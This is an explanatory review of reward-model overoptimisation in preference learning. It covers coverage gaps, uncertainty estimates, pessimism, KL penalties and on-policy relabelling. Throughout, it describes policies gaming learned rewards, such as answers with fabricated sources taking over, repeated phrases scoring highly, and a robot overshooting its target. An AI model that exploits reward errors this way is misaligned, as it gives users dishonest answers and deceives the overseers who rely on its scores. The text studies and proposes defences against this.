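Their guarantee also requires a cautious method, which judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. This is computationally hard, and developers normally use a single fitted reward with a KL penalty instead. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for that approach, but it requires the data to cover every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They also warn that the ratio of a policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's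 can be very large even when the divergence is modest. For instance, an answer that the reference model gives about once in 1,600 times could make up half of a policy's answers at a divergence of 3 nats. The ratio is easier to bound for best-of-N, which multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N.

### Missing prompts, answers and differences

A reward model may lack training data for certain prompts, such as legal questions when its annotators saw only casual conversation. Users determine how often these prompts arise, so training the policy doesn't make them more common. The reward model may also lack data for certain kinds of answer, which is more dangerous because training can make those answers more common. If a style missing from the reward model's data scores well, it can become the policy's usual style even if it was rare at first.

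The data can also lack a difference between paired answers when no individual answer is missing. In the earlier example, both answers in a pair always have the same number of fabricated sources. Answers with and without fabricated sources can both be common in the data, which keeps the simple ratio small, but the preference coefficient is still infinite. Zhan and colleagues show that the simple ratio limits the preference coefficient, but their proof assumes that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, which isn't true when they are matched this way.

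Two features can also always vary together in the training pairs. If each unit of accuracy comes with a unit of length, weights of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length fit the labels exactly as well as a weight of 1 on each. The reward model may then favour long answers even though the annotators do not, and someone who sees only its scores can't tell this from annotator bias.

### When extrapolation works

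Missing data does no harm if the reward model can work out the right score from other answers. Song and colleagues give an example with three answers, each described by two features. Answer A has features (1, 0), B has (½, ½) and C has (0, 1). The true weights are 10 and 1, so the rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1. The training data compares only A with B.

With enough labels, the reward model learns that A is better than B by 4.5. Moving from B to C changes the features by the same amounts as moving from A to B, so a linear model must also score C 4.5 below B. The model therefore scores C correctly relative to A and B, even though C was not in its training data. Song and colleagues describe C as the best answer, which would require swapping the two weights, but the extrapolation would still be correct.

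The comparison of A with B does not determine how an answer D with features (1, 1) ranks against A. It shows only that the first weight exceeds the second by 9. Weights of 10 and 1 satisfy this, and so do 5 and −4. D scores 1 higher than A with the first pair of weights and 4 lower with the second. More comparisons of A with B would not show which pair is right.

Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 100 answers, 16 features and 10,000 preference pairs drawn from half of the answers, with the best answer in the other half. Both DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model made that answer more likely, even as the preferred answers in the training data became less likely. The researchers then removed the shared features, so that learning about one answer provided no information about another. DPO raised the average probability of answers outside the data, although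 the data contained no information about whether they were good.

The successful cases depend on the true reward being linear in features the model already has. A language model's features come from pretraining, and nobody knows in advance which differences between answers they capture in a way that generalizes to new answers.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and answers

An early measurement used translation. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a DeBERTa reward model and a set of English summaries that people had compared. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results:

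| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

When LeVine and colleagues translated the answers, the reward model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. When they translated the prompts, it lost about 9%. They also replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. With a few changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and the model became better calibrated than on the original text. Slightly unfamiliar answers may therefore be harder to detect than nonsense.

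Accuracy fell less than the researchers expected, even when the prompts were completely random. This is a mixed result, because it suggests that the model judged summaries largely without using the source text.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used more realistic changes, testing reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO-trained policies on datasets other than the one used for training. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, where the separate reward model was ahead in 52% of comparisons, but it was ahead in over 90% on unfamiliar data. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

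### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) examine what reward models rely on when scoring a new pair. They trained the same one-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability that models trained on it gave to the annotator's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it.

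In PRISM, whose answers come from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors of memorisation was which model had written each answer. The reward models had learned that some models' answers were usually preferred. When the annotator had chosen the less popular model's answer, the reward models did badly on new pairs and got training pairs right mainly by memorising them. When a single model had written both answers, performance fell substantially, especially on training pairs. Best-of-N always compares answers from a single policy, so having learned which models' answers people prefer doesn't help a reward model choose between them.

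In the other dataset, the reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Their English and choice of topics differed little from the others', but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised this group's choices. The models also predicted that people would prefer longer answers and answers that complied with the request, and had to memorise the exceptions.

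These results are associations, and the individual scores are imprecise because performance on each unseen pair was estimated from only five models, but a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. The results also imply that a reward model looks better than it is on a test set from the same source as its training data, because the same shortcuts work there. Verhoeven and colleagues cite the finding that reward models scored markedly lower on RewardBench 2 after its designers removed prompts similar to common training data.

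### High test accuracy and failed policies

Experiments with simulated robots show how large the difference between test accuracy and results can be. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used a known true reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements correctly. They trained a reward model for each of three tasks, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

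| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon backwards, which was right until the spoon reached the mouth. The policy continued past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The learned reward averaged 277 for this policy and 124 for the successful one, while the true rewards were −27 and 129. The policy optimised the learned reward well, but the training data had too few examples from behind the head for the reward model to learn that the reward should fall there.

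Tien and colleagues then repeated the feeding task with noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model. They compared each learned reward with the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that can't affect which policy is best. A distance of zero means the two rewards are equivalent.

| Labels | Distance on the training distribution | Distance on the distribution reached by reinforcement learning |
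|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| With noise | 0.136 | 0.164 |

On the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels. This may be because, with Bradley–Terry noise, how often a movement wins shows how much better it is, whereas perfect labels show only which movement is better. Where the policy ended up, however, the reward learned from noisy labels was further from the true reward. The policy trained on it also moved much further from the training data, with an estimated KL divergence of 13.2, compared with 4.7 for the policy trained with perfect labels.

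The differences in distance are small, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Noise slightly reduced divergence in one of the four comparisons. But the same reversal occurred when Tien and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. On the training data, the larger network's distance from the truth was 0.210, compared with 0.233 for the smaller one. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.707, compared with 0.598. In both cases, choosing the reward model that fitted the training distribution better would have selected the one that was worse after reinforcement learning.

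### How a policy finds the gap

A small example shows how optimisation turns a rare error into a common one. Take the earlier reward model that gives fabricated sources no weight because no training pair differed in them. The starting policy almost always gives one of two honest answers, equally often, with true rewards of 0 and 1. Once in 1,000 times, it gives a more accurate answer with a fabricated source. That answer scores 2, but its true reward is −1. Reducing the weight of the KL penalty, β, has the following effects:

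| β | Answers with a fabricated source | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| 0.15 | 61% | 1.61 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

At first the policy mostly moves from the worse honest answer to the better one, so the true reward rises. But the fabricated answer gains probability faster than either honest answer and eventually dominates. An audit of a few hundred of the starting policy's answers would probably have missed the fabricated one. If the reward model had instead scored it too low, the policy would have avoided it. Scoring good answers too low can still do harm, but training doesn't make those errors more common.

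### What an overoptimisation curve can show

This rise and fall is the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the gain in true reward well:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). Reinforcement learning peaked at a greater divergence than best-of-N and declined more slowly as divergence grew, but the relationship between score and true reward was similar for both methods. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same divergence as smaller ones. Adding a KL penalty raised the score at a given divergence without measurably improving the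 true reward.

The model from Aouad and colleagues, described earlier, gives a reason to connect the peak with coverage, because in it a KL budget much larger than the logarithm of the number of comparisons brings little further gain. For Gao and colleagues' 90,000 comparisons, that logarithm is about 11 nats, roughly the divergence needed to choose the best of 90,000 answers. The model treats the rewards of different answers as independent, which rules out extrapolating from one answer to another. Real reward models extrapolate, so their peaks may come earlier or later than this.

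The curve alone does not show that a coverage gap caused the decline. Gao and colleagues could rule out label errors only because they generated the labels from their own standard of true reward. In the example above, the weight on fabricated sources would also be zero if the training data contained many of them but the annotators never checked sources. The scores, the policy and every row of the table would then be the same, but the cause would be a bias the annotators shared.

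Random noise can also produce such a decline when coverage is thin. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) studied a case with three answers, where the data covers the best answer well but may include a poor one in only one comparison. If the two rewards differ by 1, the poor answer wins that comparison 27% of the time. They prove that DPO and several similar methods then have at least a 10% chance of learning a clearly worse policy, however many comparisons the dataset contains. Staying close to the starting policy does not prevent this. A good starting policy can also become worse when a good answer loses its only comparison.

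Score errors that are independent of true quality can weaken the gain from selection, but they can't push the average true reward below its starting level. If the average falls below that level, such errors can't be the only cause. A coverage gap, a bias that annotators share, or a few unlucky labels on rare answers could each still explain the fall.

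## How are coverage gaps detected and closed?

Developers can detect a problem from a falling overoptimisation curve only after training, and only if they can measure true quality. Estimating the uncertainty of each score could warn them earlier. Researchers have proposed several such estimates and two ways to use them, which are to keep the policy away from answers with uncertain scores or to collect labels on those answers.

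### Variable labels and missing data

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the labels, so collecting more of them does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as relevant data accumulates.

To separate them, imagine many reward models that all fit the training data about equally well. For a new pair, each model gives a probability p that annotators will prefer answer A. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, gives the standard decomposition, which for a two-way choice becomes

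total variance of the label = variance of p between models + average of p(1 − p)

The variance between models is the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part. Three of the four pairs below come from earlier examples. Training data is plentiful for every pair except the third.

| Pair | Probabilities from the models | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good answers | 0.5 from all | 0 | 0.25 |
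| One answer is a unit more accurate, and 20% of labels flip | 0.73 from all | 0 | 0.20 |
| The answers differ in a way that no training pair did | 0.95 from half, 0.05 from half | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| One answer is five units longer and a unit less accurate, and annotators like length | 0.88 for the worse answer from all | 0 | 0.11 |

Epistemic uncertainty identifies the coverage gap. Aleatoric uncertainty rises with random label noise, but it is just as high when two answers are almost equally good, so it doesn't show that any label is wrong. The shared preference for longer answers raises neither kind of uncertainty. The last pair has the lowest total uncertainty of the four, although every model scores the worse answer higher.

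The separation is less clear when data is limited. The models then disagree about pairs like those in the training set, because each has too few labels to average out random flips. High epistemic uncertainty can therefore mean that relevant labels are missing or that there are too few of them to offset the noise.

### Estimating the uncertainty of a score

Developers most often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained with different random seeds. They use the mean of the models' scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Training full copies takes a lot of compute, so many developers instead train several small output networks, or several sets of low-rank adapters (small add-on weight matrices), on top of one language model. Dropout takes even less compute. It uses a single network to score the same answer several times, with different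 random parts switched off each time, and measures how much the scores vary.

An ensemble detects a gap only if its members extrapolate differently. In the running example, the weight on fabricated sources keeps its initial value. If that value is zero in every member, fabrication won't affect any member's score, and the ensemble won't detect the gap. For this reason, the ensembles of small output networks in *RewardUQ* use a training penalty that pulls each member toward its own random starting weights.

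The members also need a common zero point, because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores. If one member scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 11 and 12, they agree on the margin, but the lowest score always comes from the first member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

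A Bayesian estimate of uncertainty needs only one trained model. It uses a posterior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is given the data. The Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting weights, measures how quickly the fit worsens around them, and uses that rate to set the width of a normal distribution that approximates the posterior. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a reward model's low-rank adapters. An answer's score is uncertain if it depends heavily on weights that the data hardly constrains.

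The calculation is simplest when only the final linear layer is uncertain. Let z be the list of numbers that represents an answer just before scoring. The uncertainty is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + sum over training pairs of (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how close to zero the weights are assumed to be before any data arrives. Suppose 1,000 training pairs differ by one unit of accuracy, another 1,000 differ by one unit of length, and none differ in the number of fabricated sources. With λ = 1, one unit of accuracy or length adds an uncertainty of 1/√1,001, about 0.03, while one fabricated source adds 1.

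This estimate, u, works as a distance from the training data in the model's internal features. It is large for answers in directions along which training pairs rarely differed. The formula doesn't use the labels, so reversing all of them would leave u unchanged. The full Laplace formula weights each pair by p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. *RewardUQ* omits these weights to save computation, so in well-covered directions u is at most half the value the full formula gives, unless the developer rescales it. The distance also depends on the quality of the features. If the language model represents real and invented sources in the same way, an answer full of invented sources will be as close to the training data as one that cites real sources.

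A different approach trains the network to predict a distribution of scores. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, predict a mean μ and a spread s for ratings of properties such as helpfulness. In one version, training minimises

log s + (rating − μ)² / (2s²)

The best s is then the typical distance between the ratings and their mean, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. It does not reliably indicate a gap, because the network has to extrapolate s to unfamiliar answers just as it extrapolates μ. Lou and colleagues therefore also train three such models and use the largest difference between their scores to measure epistemic uncertainty.

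The more accurate version of the model draws a score from its predicted distribution and minimises the squared distance between that score and the rating. If the distribution has mean μ and standard deviation s, the average loss is (μ − rating)² + s², which is lowest when s is zero, however much the ratings vary. Starting from one public reward model, this version reached 92.9% on RewardBench, compared with 92.0% for an ordinary output layer and 91.7% for the version that does estimate the spread. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has learned how much the labels vary.

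### The ensemble experiments of 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with public models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained five small reward models on the same labels for 46,000 prompts, varying only the seed. They then combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

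In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three ensemble methods achieved a higher final true reward than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when 25% of labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, optimising the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious methods avoided it. The larger gain under noise suggests that some of the disagreement between ensemble members came from label errors that each had fitted differently.

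These results were encouraging, but the experiments did not test the ensemble on annotator bias. The same model labeled the data and judged the results, and the only errors in the labels were random flips.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on test data similar to their training data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, which test accuracy had not revealed.

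Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members differed in pretraining. On a summarisation task, best-of-N with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

Training a policy against an ensemble of reward models still amplified errors that all the members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models had learned from general preferences. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave the changed outputs higher scores.

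Some of these habits may have come from the labels, since people preferred slightly longer summaries. But people did not prefer lists, so the reward models probably made the same mistake when extrapolating beyond their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Agreement among reward models can therefore hide a coverage gap as well as a shared bias.

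The same problem affects evaluation. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences detected less overoptimisation than PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those preferences.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both results mathematically. If the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, then as the ensemble grows, a policy trained on the mean score approaches the policy that the true reward would produce. Errors that the members share don't average out, just as errors shared by a panel of annotators don't, and the policy continues to exploit them.

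### How well current estimates work

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: ensembles of 20 small output networks, ensembles of eight adapters, dropout, and the Bayesian linear layer. The base models were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and versions already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Each method gave every score an interval. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two answers did not overlap. The ranking score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

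The Bayesian linear layer performed best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of output networks when the training data was UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the ensemble both keep the language model fixed, and both did much better when built on a tuned reward model than on a general-purpose one. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence.

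Starting every member of the ensemble from the same tuned reward model may lead them to share mistakes, because they all inherit that model's features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with shared pretraining tend to share mistakes. *RewardUQ* couldn't measure how this would affect policies, because it tested the methods on RewardBench and did not train any. As the earlier proof about audits showed, results on a fixed set of answers don't determine what happens after optimisation.

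### Lowering uncertain scores

Pessimism means scoring an answer near the bottom of its plausible range. In a common form, the policy maximises

average of (reward − k × uncertainty) − β × KL divergence

where k sets the degree of caution. Another form uses the lowest score in an ensemble.

In the earlier example, an answer with a fabricated source scores 2 and beats a better, honest answer that scores 1. With the linear-layer estimates above and k = 2, the dishonest answer's score drops to 0 and the honest answer's only to 0.97, so the honest answer wins. But this depends on λ, because with λ = 100 the uncertainty for a fabricated source would be 0.1, and the dishonest answer would still win with a score of 1.8.

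An ensemble can fail in the same way. Suppose five members start with weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.3 on fabricated sources. They disagree about the dishonest answer, but the lowest score any of them gives it is 1.6. Pessimism works only if the estimated uncertainty is about as large as the actual error, and random starting weights don't ensure that.

Yang and colleagues tested pessimism on a reward model with 70 million parameters, using a larger model as the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward eventually fell as best-of-N chose from more answers. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance considerably reduced this decline. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, one policy repeated phrases such as "quality and quality". The learned reward model scored its answer 7.1, while the larger model scored it −0.9.

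Pessimism also penalises good answers that are unfamiliar. Suppose a new kind of answer has a true reward of 3, and the reward model scores it correctly but with an uncertainty of 1. The penalty would lower its score to 1, and it would lose to a familiar answer worth 1.5. The policy would then seldom produce it, so the developer would have little chance to learn that it was good. Lou and colleagues discard answers with highly uncertain scores from the policy's training data and report that the remaining rewards are more reliable, but this filtering can also remove good answers that are unfamiliar.

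Pessimism gives almost no protection against a bias learned from plentiful data. The answer that is five units longer and one unit less accurate scores 2 higher than its rival. The uncertainty in that gap is only about 0.16, so subtracting twice that amount still leaves the worse answer 1.7 ahead.

### What the KL penalty covers

Developers also use the KL penalty to keep a policy's outputs where the reward model is accurate. This works only if the starting policy's own answers resemble the training pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the answers annotators judged generally came from another source, so a policy can stay close to its starting point and still be far from the data. The penalty also applies equally to changes the reward model can score reliably and changes it can't.

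Relaxing the penalty by lowering β makes reward errors more harmful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the harm grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. If a reward model scores an answer 3 too high, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies that answer's relative probability by an extra factor of exp(3/β). That factor is about 20 when β is 1 and about 160,000 when β is 0.25.

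A KL penalty and pessimism work better together than either does alone. When Coste and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was markedly worse.

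### Discounting by two kinds of uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes using both kinds of uncertainty during policy training. The method divides the estimated value of an action by a number that grows with both kinds of disagreement. With the settings in the experiments, this is

adjusted value = value / (1 + disagreement between models + disagreement between annotators)

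The models here are five estimates of an action's long-term value. The main tests used small grids in which an agent looks for a goal worth 10 points. Some squares are traps that appear to be worth 4 points but count against the true objective. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode, while the discounted agent almost never did. The discounted agent entered it four times when it used only model disagreement and nine times when it used only annotator disagreement.

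The simulated annotators made this easier than it would be in practice. One of the three rated with five times as much random error at the traps as elsewhere, so annotator disagreement marked the places to avoid. Some of the reported figures also conflict. For the same 100 episodes on the largest grid, two tables list the ordinary agent's trap visits as 141 and about 4,290, although both show a reduction of about 93%. Singha reports an average gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the returns are 9.1 and −4.0, so the average gap must be at least 13.1. An agent would also get a true return of −4.0 by using up all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap.

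The justification for the method assumes that the expected size of the reward's error never exceeds some increasing function of the two uncertainties. This bound is useful only if errors are small whenever both uncertainties are small, which is false when annotators share a bias. If all annotators prefer longer answers and the data is plentiful, the models agree with each other and so do the annotators, but an answer five units longer still scores 4 too high. Singha acknowledges that the method preserves systematic bias in the feedback.

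Division causes a further problem for reward models trained on preference pairs, because their scores have no natural zero. Suppose one answer scores 2 with a total disagreement of 1, and another scores 1.2 with none. Discounting halves the first score to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the second answer wins. Subtracting 3 from both original scores changes no preference under the Bradley–Terry model, but the discounted scores become −0.5 and −1.8, so the first answer wins. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement instead of dividing avoids this problem. Singha tested the method on grids and simulated robots, not on language models.

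### Labelling the policy's own answers

Pessimism and the KL penalty are meant to keep the policy out of a coverage gap, but they don't close it. New labels can, and it helps to collect them on the policy's current answers, because optimisation makes answers in the gap more common. In the previous section's example, about two in every 1,000 pairs of the starting policy's answers would contain one answer with a fabrication and one without, compared with about 175 after optimisation with β = 0.25.

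*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated rounds of training in which the current policy writes pairs of answers, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to those labels. The target is the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the KL penalty. The paper's coverage coefficient, which is related to the concentrability coefficient, measures how poorly the current policy's answers represent the feature differences that matter for the target. It can be as large as exp(2r), where r is the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's.

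Leaving out logarithmic factors, a round with n labels gives a new distance of at most

new r = √(c × coverage / n)

where c is a constant that depends on the problem. A smaller distance means better coverage, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. If r starts at 3, coverage takes its largest possible value and n is 200 times c, the bound improves as follows:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
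|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

If the developer instead collected all four batches from the starting policy, the bound would be 0.71. Reaching 0.08 that way would take about 334 batches. The advantage depends on a large enough first batch, because with batches less than about a quarter of this size, the bound would not improve in the first round.

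Learning from the starting policy's answers generally requires a number of labels proportional to coverage divided by the square of the target error. If each round uses new answers, the starting coverage multiplies only the logarithm of one over the target error. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting the most labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters. In their experiments with language models, DPO on the policy's own answers beat DPO on a fixed dataset and improved steadily with each round. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for that reward.

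### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can reduce the number of labels further by choosing informative pairs to label, which is called active selection. It uses the same uncertainty estimates as pessimism, but to find uncertain answers rather than avoid them. In the running example, adding another pair that differs in accuracy would change almost nothing, because the data already contains 1,000 such pairs. Adding 99 pairs that differ by one fabricated source would reduce the uncertainty for that feature from 1 to 0.1.

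The choice of which pairs to label should depend on epistemic uncertainty. Some methods instead select pairs for which the reward model gives a small margin, but these include near-ties and pairs with very noisy labels, where more labels may add little. Selecting by small margin can also miss a gap entirely. In the example, the reward model scores the dishonest answer a full point above the honest one, so it appears to have a clear preference.

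Kim and colleagues also propose a selection method that needs no uncertainty estimate during training. Half of the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and answers, chosen in advance so that no direction in feature space is poorly covered. They prove that two rounds of this are enough, however poor the starting policy's coverage. Choosing the fixed set exactly requires a calculation over every prompt and every possible answer, so a developer working with a language model would have to approximate it with a limited sample.

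### New labels with old errors

If some of the new labels are randomly flipped, the repair is slower but still useful. With 20% of labels flipped, the weight on fabricated sources calculated earlier, about −1.2, would still rank the honest answer above the dishonest one.

Annotators who never check sources are a more serious problem. Their labels leave the weight near zero, but the estimated uncertainty still falls to 0.1 after 99 pairs, as it would with careful annotators. The pessimistic score of the dishonest answer then rises from 0 to 1.8, above the honest answer's 0.97. Pessimism could guard against the coverage gap, but not against the annotator bias that replaced it, because the estimated uncertainty is now low.

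The same applies to tastes that already affect the training data. Kim and colleagues note that if the annotator is inexact, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead of the true ones. Annotators who prefer long answers would confirm the weight of 0.8 in every round, as the answers grew steadily longer. AI judges make frequent relabelling affordable, but their biases also recur in every round.

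Labelling the policy's own answers closes a coverage gap only if the people or programs doing the labelling can recognise what is wrong with those answers. If an answer cites fabricated sources, for example, someone has to look the sources up.

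## Can a developer tell which failure is present?

A developer usually starts from a symptom, such as a high score for a poor answer, and has to work back to the cause. Most advice on preference data is for developers who already know the cause. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests length-controlled evaluation for a bias toward long answers, periodic audits for labels that drift over time, and further data collection for unusual outputs from the policy. No single test can reliably identify the cause, but two or three together can narrow it down.

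### Five tests

The table lists the results to expect from five tests, inferred from the evidence in earlier sections. The tests are not a validated protocol, because nobody seems to have run all five on reward models with known failures to see how often they give the right diagnosis. "Comparable" annotators have the same background, instructions and time as the original annotators.

| Test | Random noise | Shared bias | Coverage gap |
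|---|---|---|---|
| Ask comparable annotators about the training pairs again | Most wrong labels change | Most wrong labels recur | New labels confirm the old ones |
| Ask better-informed annotators about the training pairs | They reject labels in no consistent direction | They reject labels that favour one property | They accept the labels |
| Edit one feature of an answer and score it again | The score moves the right way, but too little | The score rises with a feature that shouldn't matter | The score ignores a feature that should matter, or moves arbitrarily |
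| Measure disagreement within an ensemble | Low with plentiful data, high with little | Low with plentiful data | High, if the members extrapolate differently |
| Ask comparable annotators about the optimised policy's answers | On the whole, they agree with the reward model | They agree with it, even about poor answers | They contradict it |

Having comparable annotators relabel the same pairs mainly tests for noise, because a slip seldom recurs. In the earlier example with 20% of labels flipped, the worse answer gets 27% of the labels, so a new annotator would repeat a wrong label about a quarter of the time. Where annotators favor longer answers, a new annotator would repeat the error 57% of the time, or 88% on the pair with the largest difference in length. The rate at which two annotators disagree is a poor substitute, because it is 40% in the noisy example and 49% in the 57% case, which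 is closer to an even split. If the developer doesn't know which labels are wrong, relabeling can't separate bias from a coverage gap, because new annotators mostly confirm the labels in both cases.

The choice of annotators affects what this test can find. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute labelling error to the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and slips caused by fatigue or distraction. Having the same person label an item again reveals only the slips. Having someone else label it also reveals personal tendencies, but neither reveals mistakes that everyone makes because the item is ambiguous. If strain affects choices, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, new annotators under the same strain would repeat the resulting errors.

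Better-informed annotators, such as experts with time to check sources, can in principle tell all three failures apart. But experts who share the original annotators' taste will accept the biased labels, so the bias will look like a coverage gap. If the developer hasn't thought of the property that annotators favour, the errors will seem scattered and the bias will look like label noise.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares pairwise preferences between clinical answers with grades on a safety rubric. The preferred answers were longer, and preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical grades on both short and long cases. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels would weaken a positive association but not reverse it, so the preferences must have leaned toward something other than safety, possibly length.

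Editing one feature of an answer shows how that feature affects the reward model's score, but not why. Label noise is easy to miss because the developer rarely knows how much the score should have changed. The test also can't distinguish annotator bias from a coverage gap, since either can make the model favour longer answers or fail to penalise fabricated sources.

It is also hard to change only one feature. To make a vague answer precise, Bharadwaj and colleagues tell a language model to go deeper into one aspect while keeping the length about the same. The new answer therefore covers fewer aspects, which may itself affect the score.

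A developer can't use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to tell label noise from annotator bias when data is plentiful, or label noise from a coverage gap when data is scarce. If the models share their pretraining, a coverage gap can also look like annotator bias.

*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) looks instead for disagreement between the reward model and the starting policy. The method standardises the rewards and the policy's log-probabilities across several answers to a prompt, then takes the absolute difference for each answer. In one example, neither model's safety training had covered environmental damage, and the reward model gave a high score to advice on hiding toxic waste, which the policy was unlikely to write. This disagreement revealed a coverage gap, but in other cases the reward model was right and the policy lacked the knowledge.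 The measure helps a developer choose which answers to send to people, but it doesn't identify the failure. It would also miss a bias that the policy and the reward model share.

Labels on the optimised policy's own answers are especially valuable because identical scores on a fixed audit set can accompany opposite outcomes, as Lamparth and colleagues proved. For example, the reward model scores the earlier answer with a fabricated source one point above a better, honest answer. Annotators who check sources would choose the honest answer 88% of the time. Annotators who never check them would choose it only 27% of the time, which is the rate the reward model predicts. With 20 labels, the honest answer would get about 18 votes from annotators who check sources and about 5 from those who don't.

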